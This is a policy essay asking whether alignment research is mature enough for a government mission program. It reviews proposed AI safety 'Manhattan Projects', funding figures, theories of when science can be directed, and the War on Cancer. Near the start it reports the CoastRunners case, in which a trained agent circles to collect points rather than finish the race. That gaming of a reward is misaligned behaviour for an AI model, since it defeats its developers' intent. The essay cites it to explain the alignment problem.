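# Is alignment research mature enough for a government mission program?

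## What a mission program is and what has been proposed for alignment

Alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people supervising them. The problem arises because engineers train these systems by rewarding a measurable stand-in for the intended behavior, rather than writing out that behavior line by line. The finished system has whatever habits earned the most reward.

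In a well-known case from 2016, researchers at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT, trained a program to play a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. They rewarded the program for points, which a player gets by hitting targets along the course, and assumed that it would also try to win. Instead it steered the boat in circles through a lagoon where targets kept reappearing. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the program still outscored human players. The code had no bug, but it rewarded something slightly different from what the researchers wanted. Anyone watching the game can see the mistake, but alignment researchers worry about systems whose work people can no longer check by watching.

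Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, whether or not it makes them safer, and it overlaps with alignment research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and training then pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Rosenblatt (2025) points out in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* that researchers developed this as an alignment method, but leading companies use it largely because it makes better products. A government that funds alignment may therefore end up paying for a more capable chatbot, and anyone who tries to count alignment spending has to decide whether to include such work.

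### Mission programs and other ways to pay for research

A mission program is a publicly funded research effort with a stated practical goal, a large dedicated budget and an office that directs the work towards the goal. Most also have a deadline. Apollo, for example, had a large budget and was directed by NASA, with the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the 1960s. The directing office distinguishes a mission program from other well-funded research. Its staff decide which problems need solving and in what order, assign them to laboratories and contractors, and can end a line of work that they think is unlikely to succeed.

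Governments fund much of their basic science differently, through investigator-led research. The scientists who apply for the money choose the questions, and other scientists judge the applications, so government officials don't need to know where the field should go next. The common complaint is that reviewers favor safe proposals. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that peer review can discourage more ambitious proposals, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Lays Out ‘Golden Age’ AI Vision for American Science*.

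With a prize, the sponsor instead describes a result and pays whoever achieves it first. The sponsor doesn't need to know how to achieve the result but must be able to recognize it. Small agencies such as DARPA, the US Defense Department's office for high-risk research, fall in between. They hire program managers for a few years at a time and let them fund projects that a review panel would probably reject.

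Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, recommends choosing among such tools according to the maturity of the technology. Fundamental questions call for small, fast grants. More than 10% of the projects in an earlier National Science Foundation (NSF) program of that kind were tied to transformative results. Where researchers can already define clear technical milestones, Kraprayoon prefers focused research organizations, teams set up to reach one technical target, and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product before anyone has made it. This rule is sensible, and it makes the choice of tool for alignment depend on how mature the field is.

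The University of Washington's *OSTP releases Science A New Golden Age report* (2026) reproduces a summary of the White House's July 2026 plan for American science. The plan calls for more support for individual scientists and more agencies modeled on DARPA. It also calls for national missions that unite government, industry and universities around ambitious goals.

### The proposals

Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst, made an early and detailed case in May 2023, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He gave the project five jobs:

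- bring the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols;
- build government-owned data centers with no connection to outside networks;
- compel the companies to collaborate on alignment research, and to train and test risky models in those secure facilities;
- give academic researchers access to large models so that they can study the internals;
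- provide a computing platform for the government's own models.

The Department of Energy or another civilian agency would oversee the venture. Hammond put the cost of the large training runs at "several billion dollars" and noted that the original Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in 2023 dollars.

Hammond's economic argument is that companies explore only the parts of AI research that might be profitable. No firm, he wrote, was racing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that performs worse but is easier to understand. A firm would also find it hard to justify deliberately training a model to behave badly to study how that happens. He pointed to an OpenAI experiment in which GPT-4, then the company's best model, wrote explanations of the individual units, or neurons, inside the much older and smaller GPT-2. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons received an explanation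 that accounted for most of what they did. He blamed the market for how far understanding lagged behind capability.

Hammond also asked the government to train models far more powerful than private firms could then justify, so that researchers would encounter dangerous behavior early and in a secure setting. That makes his plan partly a capabilities program. This part of the plan relied on a guess that the market would not soon fund such models, which quickly became outdated. He gave $200 million as an upper estimate for the cost of training GPT-4. Two years later, *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put the largest training run to date, for the private company xAI's Grok 3, at roughly twenty times the computation of GPT-4. Investors were willing to pay for scale. Hammond's argument holds up better for models built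 to be understood, because there it does not depend on that guess.

In the same month, a sociologist at the University of Chicago proposed a "San Francisco Project" in Salon. Governments would fund it jointly, and it would work only on safety and alignment. The author warned that it would otherwise become another force pushing capabilities forward, which is close to a direct objection to Hammond's bigger training runs. The author left open whether the project would be a single isolated facility housing researchers and hardware, large grants to safety laboratories at several universities, or cash prizes. The only sum in the proposal is a possible $1 billion prize for a complete solution to the alignment problem. Only the single facility looks much like a mission program, and only if someone directs the researchers there.

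The Salon author also conceded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI system share society's values or how to be sure that it was safe, and meant this as a reason to spend heavily and soon. A skeptic could conclude from the same concession that nobody could yet direct the spending, and would add that a billion-dollar prize needs judges who can tell a real solution from one that only sounds plausible.

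Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the software company AE Studio, wants DARPA-style public support for neglected alignment ideas. He argues that most money goes to a small cluster of safe research directions, while big discoveries have often come from the fringe. His model is military engineering, where years of public investment turned precision guidance from million-dollar prototypes into affordable parts. He also proposes some cheaper measures: computing credits, grants or preferential contracts for firms that adopt good alignment methods, a share of the computing power on federal land for alignment work, and AI agents that do alignment research themselves. He does not propose a budget.

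To show that alignment research is worth its expense, he lists ten papers in which methods related to alignment also improved performance. Several of them report better accuracy on problems such as mathematics, where anyone can check the answer. Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors is a very different problem. The commercial argument also weakens the case for public money, because companies have good reason to fund work that improves their products. The case for the neglected ideas still stands, but AE Studio has a stake in it because it runs a research program of that kind.

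Kraprayoon's plan, published by the Federation of American Scientists in June 2025, is the most modest and specific. DARPA and the NSF would lead a consortium of agencies, companies and universities. Companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models, and would get early use of the results and full commercial rights. The consortium would study how to predict and evaluate the behavior of AI systems, how to secure the hardware they run on, and how to manage large numbers of AI agents, meaning systems that act on their own. A fellowship for young researchers, with its own small-grants budget, would cost about $40 million a year. Without new money, agencies could move 5–10% of their existing AI research funds to the subject. Kraprayoon calls this work assurance and security research. It overlaps with alignment where it deals with deception and unexpected behavior, but protecting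 a data center from theft does not change a model's goals.

A much more prominent proposal shares a name with these four, but it is for a program to advance AI capabilities rather than alignment. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a program modeled on the Manhattan Project its top recommendation. Berg and Ho quote the program's purpose as "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Commission wanted the United States to have it first. In the press, "AI Manhattan Project" can refer to either kind of program.

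### The scale of the money

At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US economic output in a year, and NASA took about 0.8% during Apollo. Berg and Ho convert these shares to $122 billion and $244 billion a year in the 2025 economy. The first figure is five times Hammond's $24 billion for the whole Manhattan Project because Hammond adjusted the total bill for inflation, while Berg and Ho applied the same share of output to a much larger economy. Share of output is a better measure of the strain on a country, and by that measure none of the alignment proposals comes close to a wartime effort.

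The Genesis Mission is the nearest thing the United States now has to a mission program in AI. President Trump launched it in November 2025, and the Department of Energy leads it. Its goal is to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Federal officials have compared it to the Manhattan Project and Apollo (MeriTalk, *DOE announces first 278 Genesis Mission projects*). In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion in commitments from over 15 agencies, not all of it new money. Kratsios told Congress that the money would come out of the NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

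Little or none of the Genesis Mission's money seems to go to alignment. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 18 challenges, including the causes of chronic disease, the electricity grid, new materials, quantum computers and the design of weapons components. The group of challenges on emerging threats covers biological and nuclear dangers but not AI itself. The awards announced in October in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) also go to other work, such as a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures and software to run particle accelerators. Some of the 297 projects the department had by then may touch on how to make AI systems reliable, but alignment is not among the program's goals.

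Genesis also shows how loosely officials use the word "mission". The Energy Department's first round offered about $293 million across 278 projects. The largest award, for AI in nuclear energy, was $60 million of that over three years, according to the American Institute of Physics. The other 277 projects average less than $1 million each, which looks more like a large themed grants competition than an office directing work towards one result.

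It is hard to say how much the world spends on alignment research today, because none of the four proposals gives a baseline and companies, which employ many of the researchers, do not publish what their alignment teams cost. In September 2025, the researcher Stephen McAleese independently estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety, a slightly wider field. That figure is rough and more than a year old. If each person costs between $300,000 and $1 million a year, including computing, the total is between $180 million and $600 million. The cost per person is an assumption, and a few very large experiments could push the total higher. Still, a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project's peak year would make the field's budget hundreds of times larger, and even Hammond's several billion dollars would make it several times larger.

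Direct public money is even scarcer, although Britain already makes grants for alignment research through its Alignment Project. In the United States, the natural place for such work is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small Commerce Department office that began as the AI Safety Institute. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Defense Department alone plans to put more than a hundred times that into Genesis in fiscal 2027.

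A bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would give the center a permanent basis in law and authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that amount insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know how much the center needs. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25, 2026, the last legislative step that AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists. GovCIO Media has since described the center as "newly authorized", which would mean that the bill had become law, but the phrase probably refers loosely to the committee's vote. In that case, the law provides only one year's appropriation. The bill covers research, development and evaluation of AI systems in general, and its stated purpose is continued US leadership, so it would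 not create a mission program for alignment.

### Two separate questions

The case for a large alignment program depends on whether the field is ready and whether directed money would help or harm it. People on both sides tend to conflate these questions. A field is ready when researchers know enough that outside direction towards a practical goal is likely to succeed. An unready field can still gain a great deal from funding if the money goes to many people with different ideas and nobody at the center picks among them. Directed money can harm even a field that is ready in most respects if an office chooses its favorite method a few years too early, and then has too many buildings, contracts and careers tied up in that method to change course.

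## How to tell whether a field is ready to be directed

Scientists have long told governments that a field needs more basic understanding before anyone can direct it towards a practical goal. The economist Richard Nelson (2002), in *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How*, mostly agrees, but he concedes that scientists often make this argument in a self-serving way. Advocates of a large program, in contrast, have an incentive to say that the field is ready. A sponsor therefore needs a way to judge readiness that does not depend on the opinions of the people who would receive the money.

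Two accounts from outside AI offer tests of whether a field is ready to be directed. In the 1970s, a group of German scholars looked at how complete a science's theory is. Decades later, Nelson and the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz looked instead at the technology that the research is supposed to improve.

### The finalization thesis

Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn worked together at a Max Planck Institute in Starnberg. They wanted to explain how economic and political goals could guide the development of scientific theory itself, rather than only the use of finished results. They called this process finalization, from the Latin *finis*, an end or purpose.

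They took up Thomas Kuhn's ideas about how sciences mature, as Mayntz (1998) points out. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn argued that a mature science has a paradigm, a set of theories, methods and model solutions that its members take for granted. Scientists who share a paradigm mostly agree on which problems are worth solving and what would count as a solution. Without one, rival schools start from different assumptions, collect different facts and reject each other's standards. A field in that state is called pre-paradigmatic, and some alignment researchers describe their own field that way.

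Kuhn wrote mainly about how one paradigm replaces another. The Starnberg group was more interested in what happens after scientists have answered a paradigm's main questions, and divided the development of a fundamental science into three phases.

In the exploratory phase, no theory is strong enough to show which problems matter or in what order to tackle them. Researchers experiment on whatever looks interesting, classify what they find and propose competing theories. Chemistry was in this phase before Lavoisier and Dalton, and genetics before the discovery of the double helix. Supporters of the thesis also put modern cancer research there.

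In the theory-building phase, a leading theory determines which problems researchers work on. Their aim is to improve the theory, and a sponsor with other goals would mostly distract them.

The last phase begins when the theory is more or less complete. The group used the term "closed theory" for one that small changes can no longer improve, according to the publisher's description of *Finalization in Science* (Schäfer, 1983). Newtonian mechanics is the usual example. Scientists can still extend such a theory in many directions, but it gives them no reason to prefer one direction to another, so a government or a company can supply that reason.

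This last phase still involves research, because scientists can seldom derive the theory of a special case from the fundamental theory by logic alone. For instance, physicists had the basic equations of fluid flow by the middle of the nineteenth century but could not solve them for the air around a wing. They needed approximations, and working on the practical problem of flight helped them decide which ones were worth developing.

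The phases suggest why direction should work best late in a field's development. In the exploratory phase, an official can choose a goal, but nobody can work backwards from it to the problems researchers should solve first. Once scientists have a closed theory, they can say which approaches it rules out and what they still need to find out.

In their original paper, Böhme and his colleagues gave two ways besides theoretical maturity that a science could become open to outside goals. Some sciences, such as psychology, had partly given up looking for causal explanations and settled for describing how things function. Others had to combine their usual analytical methods with ecological ones. The group also allowed for practical problems in the exploratory phase, since these often bring a young field its money and institutions. But whether a sponsor's problem matches a productive scientific question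 is partly luck at that stage.

### Objections to the thesis

The thesis set off a dispute in Germany that lasted from 1976 to 1982. According to Seng (2014), *Die Finalisierungsthese der Starnberger Wissenschaftsphilosophen*, slides for a university seminar, critics held a conference in Munich titled "Endangered Science" and did not invite the group. Much of the anger was about whether the state should steer science at all, which is a separate question from when it can do so successfully.

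Philosophers also denied that closed theories exist. Newtonian mechanics looked finished in 1880, but within fifty years physicists had replaced it for very fast and very small objects. A defender can reply that engineers still use Newton's laws to design bridges, and that a sponsor only needs a theory that is reliable for the problem at hand, of which there are plenty. A defender who says this keeps the practical advice but concedes part of the thesis, because readiness then depends on the particular problem rather than the stage that a whole science has reached.

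A more damaging objection comes from the history of technology. Yaqub (2015), in *Explaining Variation in Medical Innovation*, says that steam engines came before thermodynamics, airplanes before aerodynamics and transistors before solid-state physics. The steam engine is the best example, the airplane is a weaker one, and the transistor is a poor one, since its inventors at Bell Labs drew on a quantum theory of solids that physicists had worked out in the 1930s. But the steam engine alone shows that people can build and keep improving something useful without knowing why it works.

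Nelson explains that a strong theory helps inventors avoid dead ends and gives them cheap tests, such as wind tunnels for aircraft and pilot plants for chemicals. Inventors without a theory can still make steady progress if they can vary what they do, see clearly which variations work and repeat the successful ones. Sailors, for example, learned that limes prevent scurvy long before anyone had heard of vitamins. The knowledge spread because limes are well-defined objects, so a ship's captain could follow the instruction to eat them with little risk of error.

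Nelson also thinks that clear experiments on a technology help to create the theory behind it. If he is right, a government that refuses to fund practical work until the theory is finished may delay the theory too. But he calls it "a poor bet, and a likely waste of money" to spend heavily on improving practice where understanding is weak, because few ideas are likely to beat existing practice and evidence about whether a new one works tends to be late and inconclusive. He would first fund research that makes the problem easier to understand, and he warns that this can take a very long time.

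The finalization thesis is therefore too strict if it means that a field must always have a mature theory before it can be directed. It is still right that without one, a sponsor has no way to choose among approaches before paying for them. Trial and error can make up for that only where the errors are easy to see.

### Three rules for technological fixes

Sarewitz and Nelson made a similar idea into a practical guide in a 2008 article in *Nature*. They wanted to know why research has solved some social problems and made little difference to others. Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, reproduces their answer, which in plainer words is:

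- the technology itself must contain most of the causal link between the problem and its solution;
- people must be able to judge its effects by criteria that are fairly clear and uncontroversial;
- research is most likely to be decisive when it improves a standardized technical core that already exists.

They illustrated the rules by comparing vaccination with teaching children to read. Researchers have studied both heavily, and nearly everyone wants both to succeed.

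A vaccine contains almost everything needed to prevent the disease. The nurse needs only modest skill, and the patient doesn't have to understand or practice anything. Vaccination therefore works well even in the American health care system, which Sarewitz and Nelson call "notoriously dysfunctional" (ASU News, *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*). A method of teaching reading, by contrast, works only through a teacher, and the result also depends on the other children in the class and on what happens at home.

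The effects of vaccines are easy to see. Roger Pielke, in *The Covid Vaccine and Learning to Love the Technological Fix*, gives the example of polio, which struck almost 58,000 Americans in a single year in the early 1950s and none in 2000. But the lasting effects of a method of teaching reading may take years to appear, and people disagree about which effects matter. Nelson adds that methods that succeed in an experimental school have consistently been hard to repeat elsewhere. Often nobody can describe the original method precisely enough to tell whether a second teacher is using it.

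The technical core of vaccination is the vaccine, which is more than two centuries old. It came from folk wisdom and trial and error, and every later generation of researchers has been able to improve on something that already worked. Reading teachers have many methods, but none has dominated for long. Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that reading instruction had become more effective, even over a century.

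Some education researchers would dispute that. Douglas Carnine of the University of Oregon complains that educators often ignore clear findings about how to teach first-graders to read, which he takes as a sign that education is not yet a mature profession. Newkirk (2009), however, is skeptical of "reading science" and notes that almost every product for teaching reading now claims to be backed by research. If Carnine is right, Sarewitz and Nelson underrate what researchers know. His complaint still fits their point about technology, because a vaccine protects a patient whether or not the nurse accepts the research behind it. It is much harder for a program to deliver knowledge that works only when thousands of practitioners choose to apply it.

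The rules may be sound, but applying them takes a lot of judgment, and even Sarewitz and Nelson, who wrote them, could misjudge which technology met them best. They applied the rules to climate change and concluded, as Hill reports, that research should focus on removing carbon dioxide from the air rather than on low-carbon energy. Since then the price of solar panels has fallen by more than 90%, while carbon-removal machines remain expensive and capture a tiny fraction of emissions. In hindsight solar power met the rules well, because it had a standardized core in the silicon cell and anyone could measure progress in dollars per watt.

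According to ASU News, Sarewitz and Nelson wanted sponsors of research on problems that fail the rules to describe it honestly, as a search for basic knowledge and new approaches that could succeed only in the long term and might well fail. They did not advise governments to abandon these problems. A sponsor who followed their advice could still give the research a large budget but could not promise a delivery date.

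Vaccination is also an unusually favorable example. Sarewitz later wrote in *The Vaccine Exception* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021) that vaccines are "an exception, not an exemplar". He compared them with cloth masks, whose benefit depends on the material, the fit, the distance between people and much else, so scientists are hardly more certain about it than they were a century ago. Most research problems lie between the two, and a field can fall well short of vaccination and still benefit from direction.

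### A whole field or a single problem

Even within vaccination, researchers have done far better against some diseases than others. HIV is the best-known failure. In the 1980s the US health secretary predicted a vaccine within two years. By the time Yaqub wrote, HIV vaccine research was receiving almost $1 billion a year. The largest trial, which involved about 16,000 people and cost $119 million, had found only a limited and temporary effect.

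Money and a technical core were both available, so Yaqub looked for another explanation. He argues that vaccine researchers learn either by testing in people or by testing in animals that develop a similar disease, and that HIV makes both very difficult. People do not clear the virus naturally, so a vaccine that accidentally infected a volunteer would do permanent harm, and researchers have no example of natural immunity to copy. The virus also mutates so fast that six years after infection, it can vary as much within one patient as influenza does across the world during an outbreak. And researchers had no animal that was a good substitute for a human patient.

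Yaqub then sorted HIV/AIDS and 33 other diseases by the same two conditions. Ten were too dangerous to explore in people and had no good animal model. These ten, which included AIDS, malaria, tuberculosis and dengue fever, had either no vaccine or a poor one. Measles, mumps and rubella also lacked good animal models, but they are usually mild enough that researchers could test vaccines in people, and all three now have effective vaccines.

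The fit is imperfect. Yaqub sorted the diseases after he knew the outcomes, and syphilis and chlamydia have usable animal models but no licensed vaccine. Health authorities have also approved vaccines for malaria and dengue in recent years, so a problem in the difficult group is not necessarily hopeless. But the comparison shows that readiness can differ greatly between problems that the same kind of scientist studies with the same kind of tool.

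Readiness can differ even between two goals for the same disease. While work on an HIV vaccine stalled, researchers developed drug combinations that let patients live normal lives. They could test early drugs with severe side effects on desperately ill patients who had few alternatives, but it would have been unethical to take such risks with a vaccine for healthy people.

Readiness can also change. Diphtheria, polio and yellow fever all began in the difficult group. Researchers found new techniques and better animal models, and vaccines followed for all three. If a problem isn't ready, a sponsor can therefore fund work on the missing test methods instead of waiting for someone to find them or funding the final product too early.

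Calling a whole field mature or immature hides the differences that a sponsor most needs to know about, so it makes most sense to judge readiness for a stated goal at a stated time. The wider field still matters because it supplies the theories, instruments and trained people.

### Four tests of readiness

These accounts suggest four tests. The first, whether the field has a causal theory, comes from the finalization thesis. The second, whether it has a technical core, comes from Sarewitz and Nelson. The third is whether it has a ground-truth signal, meaning an observation that shows whether the work is succeeding whatever the researchers think. Such a signal is central to Sarewitz and Nelson's rules and to Nelson's earlier theory. The fourth is whether planners can divide the goal into parts, because a mission program's office has to assign work to separate laboratories and contractors.

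| Test | Pass | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Causal theory | Researchers can explain what produces the problem, and can use the explanation to rule out most approaches before trying them. | Rival theories favor different approaches, and no experiment has settled which is right. |
| Ground-truth signal | Observers can see whether an attempt worked soon enough to correct the next one, and researchers with different views accept the result. | Success is a matter of expert opinion, shows up only when it is too late to change course, or rests on a stand-in that can improve while the real problem does not. |
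| Technical core | A working method already exists, other people can reproduce it, and further research makes it measurably better. | Every approach is still a proposal, or works only for its inventors or in conditions far from those of the real problem. |
| Divisible goal | Planners can specify the parts, separate teams can build and test them, and the parts work when combined. | The solution to one part keeps changing what the others must do, or every part passes its own test and the whole still fails. |

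Nelson's work shows what it takes to divide a goal among specialists. He doubts that any small group at Boeing knows in full detail how to build a modern airliner. The company can still build one, because its engineers know how to fit together the work of specialists who understand only their own part. Those specialists can also work away from the finished aircraft, since testing a wing in a wind tunnel is a good guide to how it will behave in flight. Education researchers have no equivalent of the wind tunnel, because they cannot separate a lesson from the class it is taught in. Nelson adds that other people must be able to reproduce a result before they can build on it; otherwise, a program with a hundred laboratories would get a hundred separate results.

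The ground-truth signal matters most of these tests, so just counting passes would be misleading. With a clear signal and a technical core, researchers can make progress by trial and error even if their theory is weak, as the early vaccine makers did. Without a signal, a directing office can't tell which of its contractors has succeeded, and a larger budget gives it more results that it can't rank. A good causal theory can partly make up for a slow signal by letting researchers predict the final outcome from quick tests, but only if they have checked such predictions against real outcomes.

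As a program grows, it matters more whether planners can divide its goal into parts. A small team in constant contact can work on a problem that nobody knows how to divide, but an office with billions of dollars has to divide it among contractors. If it does this badly, each contractor may meet its specification without bringing the goal any closer.

Tests of historical programs should use only what people knew when the program began, because success makes the early knowledge look more solid than it did at the time, and failure makes the early doubts look more obvious. Many programs will pass a test only in part, for instance when the signal is clear for an early stage but not for the final goal. The office can then reasonably direct the early stage and leave research on the rest open to competing ideas.

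## The War on Cancer: a cure sought before the causes were known

American cancer research in 1971 is a useful first case because scientists argued about whether the field was ready before Congress committed the money, so their doubts were not formed in hindsight. Opponents of a large alignment program also often cite it.

### How the National Cancer Act came about

On December 9, 1969, less than five months after the first Moon landing, a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post began "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer." It quoted Sidney Farber, a well-known cancer researcher who thought the country lacked only the will and "the kind of money and comprehensive planning" that had put a man on the Moon, according to Bunk's *Richard Nixon's War On Cancer Has Lessons For Biden's New Push*.

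Mary Lasker, a philanthropist whose husband had died of cancer, led the campaign. The MIT historian Robin Scheffler covers it in *A Contagious Cause* (2019), his history of the American search for cancer viruses. He told the Cancer History Project that Lasker first tried, and failed, to get Congress to fund a Manhattan Project against cancer soon after the Second World War. She then learned to work through the yearly budget, and in the 1950s she helped quintuple the funding of the National Cancer Institute (NCI).

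Her optimism had some basis. Robert Cook-Deegan, in The Cancer Letter's *The False Allure of The Cancer Cure*, traces it to childhood leukemia, a fatal disease that doctors were gradually turning into one children were likely to survive. Campaigners then spoke of curing cancer in general by 1976, although they emphasized the date less by the time Congress acted.

President Nixon took up the comparison in his 1971 State of the Union speech, asking for "the same kind of concentrated effort that split the atom", according to Memorial Sloan Kettering's *Mission Possible?*. The Senate then passed a bill to create an independent agency, which supporters described as a NASA for cancer. Experts told the House that a separate agency could waste money and isolate cancer research from the rest of medicine, and the two chambers compromised.

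The National Cancer Act, which Nixon signed on December 23, 1971, provided $1.59 billion over three years (roughly $12 billion in today's money), according to the Lasker Foundation. The NCI stayed inside the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency, but its director now reported directly to the president and had the authority to plan a national program. The institute could also make much more use of contracts. Unlike grants, which pay for investigator-led research, contracts let the institute choose the work and pay a laboratory to do it.

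### What scientists knew in 1971

Researchers had known since 1911 that a virus could cause tumors in chickens, and in the 1950s they found viruses that caused leukemia in mice. In 1964 the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. But nobody could say what goes wrong inside a cell when it turns cancerous, and scientists disagreed about how many human cancers, if any, came from viruses.

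Sol Spiegelman, who directed Columbia University's Institute of Cancer Research, compared an all-out effort to cure cancer to trying to land a man on the Moon "without knowing Newton's laws of gravity". Apollo's engineers could calculate a route to the Moon before they had a rocket that could fly it, but cancer researchers had no theory they could use to work out what a cure would have to do.

James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, worried more about who would spend the money. He expected "a massive expansion of well-intentioned mediocrity", in a passage Cook quotes from *The Emperor of All Maladies*. A government can double a budget in a year, which is faster than researchers can double the number of good ideas.

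Spiegelman was not against federal money as such. *Special Virus Cancer Program* (Wade, 1971), an investigation for the journal *Science*, reported that he held an $800,000 contract from the NCI at the time. The banker Benno Schmidt, who chaired the panel that advised the Senate on the act, largely agreed with the critics about the science. In 1995 he recalled his dismay that "we didn't know what any of those things were", meaning cancer and the other diseases the NIH studied. By his account, the panel always intended to pay for basic research, and scientists misread its plans because of the talk of a cure.

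If Schmidt was right, the two sides disagreed mainly about how the NCI would use its new powers. Scientists had some evidence of how it would use them, because it had already been directing a smaller program for seven years.

### The Special Virus Cancer Program

The NCI began this program in 1964 to find viruses that cause leukemia in people and to develop a vaccine against them. It later added other cancers. The budget rose from $10 million at the start to $49 million in fiscal 1972, somewhat more than a tenth of the institute's spending. MIT News' *In cancer research, a winding road to discovery* puts the NCI's total spending on cancer viruses over 15 years at more than $6.5 billion in 2017 dollars, more than the Human Genome Project cost.

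The planners had the polio vaccine in mind. A charity had pushed that vaccine through much faster than most experts thought possible, and its success left many skilled virologists looking for a new problem. Since viruses caused cancer in chickens and mice, these scientists expected viruses to cause it in people too.

Scheffler describes the program as a moonshot "building a rocket for a planet people couldn't agree was even out there". He searched medical journals, annual reports and congressional testimony for a discovery that had persuaded everyone else, but found none. For every advocate of the theory that viruses cause cancer in humans, there were several prominent skeptics.

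Carl Baker, who directed the NCI when the act passed, was the chief planner. He told skeptics that cancer patients could not wait for scientists to agree. At meetings he would count off how many people had died of cancer in the previous few minutes. His staff used a planning method called the Convergence Technique, adapted from defense and space programs. They listed every step from discovering a virus to mass-producing a vaccine and prepared for all of them at once. This approach saves years if the virus is found, but otherwise most of the later preparation is useless.

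The plans were charts in which arrows connected boxes with labels such as "decision point" and "immunological control". Wade found that the program's working scientists regarded the charts as a harmless absurdity. Three branch chiefs at the NCI made the real decisions, and each controlled at least as much money as the entire NIH panel that reviewed virology grants.

Outside scientists sat on the panels that reviewed contracts, but they had little power. Members could approve a contract without giving a reason but had to justify a vote against it in writing, and abstentions counted with the majority. They often received the papers on the morning of the meeting. Robert Huebner, one of the branch chiefs, had a panel of nine, of whom six held contracts from the program, two worked for the NCI, and one was independent.

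Baker defended this way of working in *An Administrative History of the National Cancer Institute's Viruses and Cancer Programs*, arguing that people who work on the whole problem full-time may understand it better than a committee that meets for three days, three times a year. This is a reasonable argument for any directing office, but it is much weaker when the office has a favorite theory and few people around it are free to disagree.

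Huebner had such a theory. In 1969 he and George Todaro, another branch chief, proposed that all animals inherit the genes of an ancient virus. According to *Kirsten Ras oncogene*, they thought chemicals, radiation and aging could start a cancer by switching on one part of these genes, which they called the oncogene. Many virologists complained to Wade that Huebner and Todaro's side of the program existed almost entirely to support this idea.

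In the second half of 1971, three teams funded by the program each announced a probable human cancer virus. Huebner and Todaro's laboratories soon concluded that the first was a mouse virus that had contaminated the cell culture. The second team had grown human cancer cells in cats, and its rivals called the virus it found a cat virus. The third team announced its virus at the same time as the second, in direct response to it. None of the three viruses turned out to cause human cancer.

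The teams could disagree like this because nobody had an accepted way to check. The standard way to prove that a microbe causes a disease is to infect a healthy host and see whether the disease follows. Researchers could do this with chickens but not with people. Wade suggested that the program could at least have set minimum criteria for announcing a discovery.

### The Zinder review

In response to complaints from scientists, including some within the NCI, the institute's advisory board appointed a committee under the molecular biologist Norton Zinder. The committee reported in March 1974, and The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants* gives its main findings. The members concluded that the program's procedures were "full of conflicts of interest". They found that the program's targets had become fuzzy since 1964 while its funds kept growing, so it seemed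 to have become "an end in itself". They blamed the almost automatic renewal of contracts for some of the poor research.

They also thought that too few scientists were getting too much of the money. In fiscal 1972 the program distributed $42 million through 131 contracts, or about $320,000 each. That year the NIH spent $120 million on 2,000 virology grants, or about $60,000 each.

The committee still considered the scientific case for seeking cancer viruses "well founded" and the total spending appropriate, and it judged that viruses probably caused some human cancers. It wanted the NCI to keep supplying standard viruses, cells and animals, and to offer them also to good scientists outside the program. But it recommended ending every existing contract within three years, opening the work to competition and giving outsiders a majority on the review panels.

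The advisory board adopted these recommendations, and the program ended in 1978. Zinder's committee was right about the viruses. MIT News says about one cancer in six has a viral origin, although that figure probably includes some cases caused by bacteria. So the program's managers were partly correct about the cause of cancer, but they were wrong to expect one main cause and to organize the work so that critics had little chance to correct them.

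### What happened to death rates

Bailar and Smith (1986) gave the best-known verdict on the wider war in *Progress Against Cancer?*. After adjusting for the aging of the population, they found that the US death rate from cancer rose 8.7% between 1962 and 1982, from about 170 to 185 deaths per 100,000 people. They concluded that the country was "losing the war against cancer".

The NCI preferred to measure survival, which was improving slightly. Bailar and Smith objected that survival rates can rise without anyone living longer. If doctors screen more people, they find more slow-growing tumors that would never have killed the patient, and these patients count as survivors. In trials of lung cancer screening, for example, the screened group had more diagnosed cancers and much better survival, but hardly fewer deaths. This is a strong argument, and it is why later studies of progress also rely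 on death rates.

Critics replied that doctors had not yet put much of the new research into practice. Eleven years later, *Cancer Undefeated* (Bailar and Gornik, 1997) found little reason to change the verdict. The death rate in 1994 was still 6% higher than in 1970, although it had peaked in 1991 and fallen by 1% since. Deaths from childhood cancers had dropped by about half, entirely because of better treatment, but only 1,699 of the 529,904 Americans who died of cancer in 1993 were under 15.

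By 2023 the cancer death rate had fallen 34% from its 1991 peak, which means about 4.8 million fewer deaths, according to the American Cancer Society (2026). *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026) attributes the decline to less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment, in that order.

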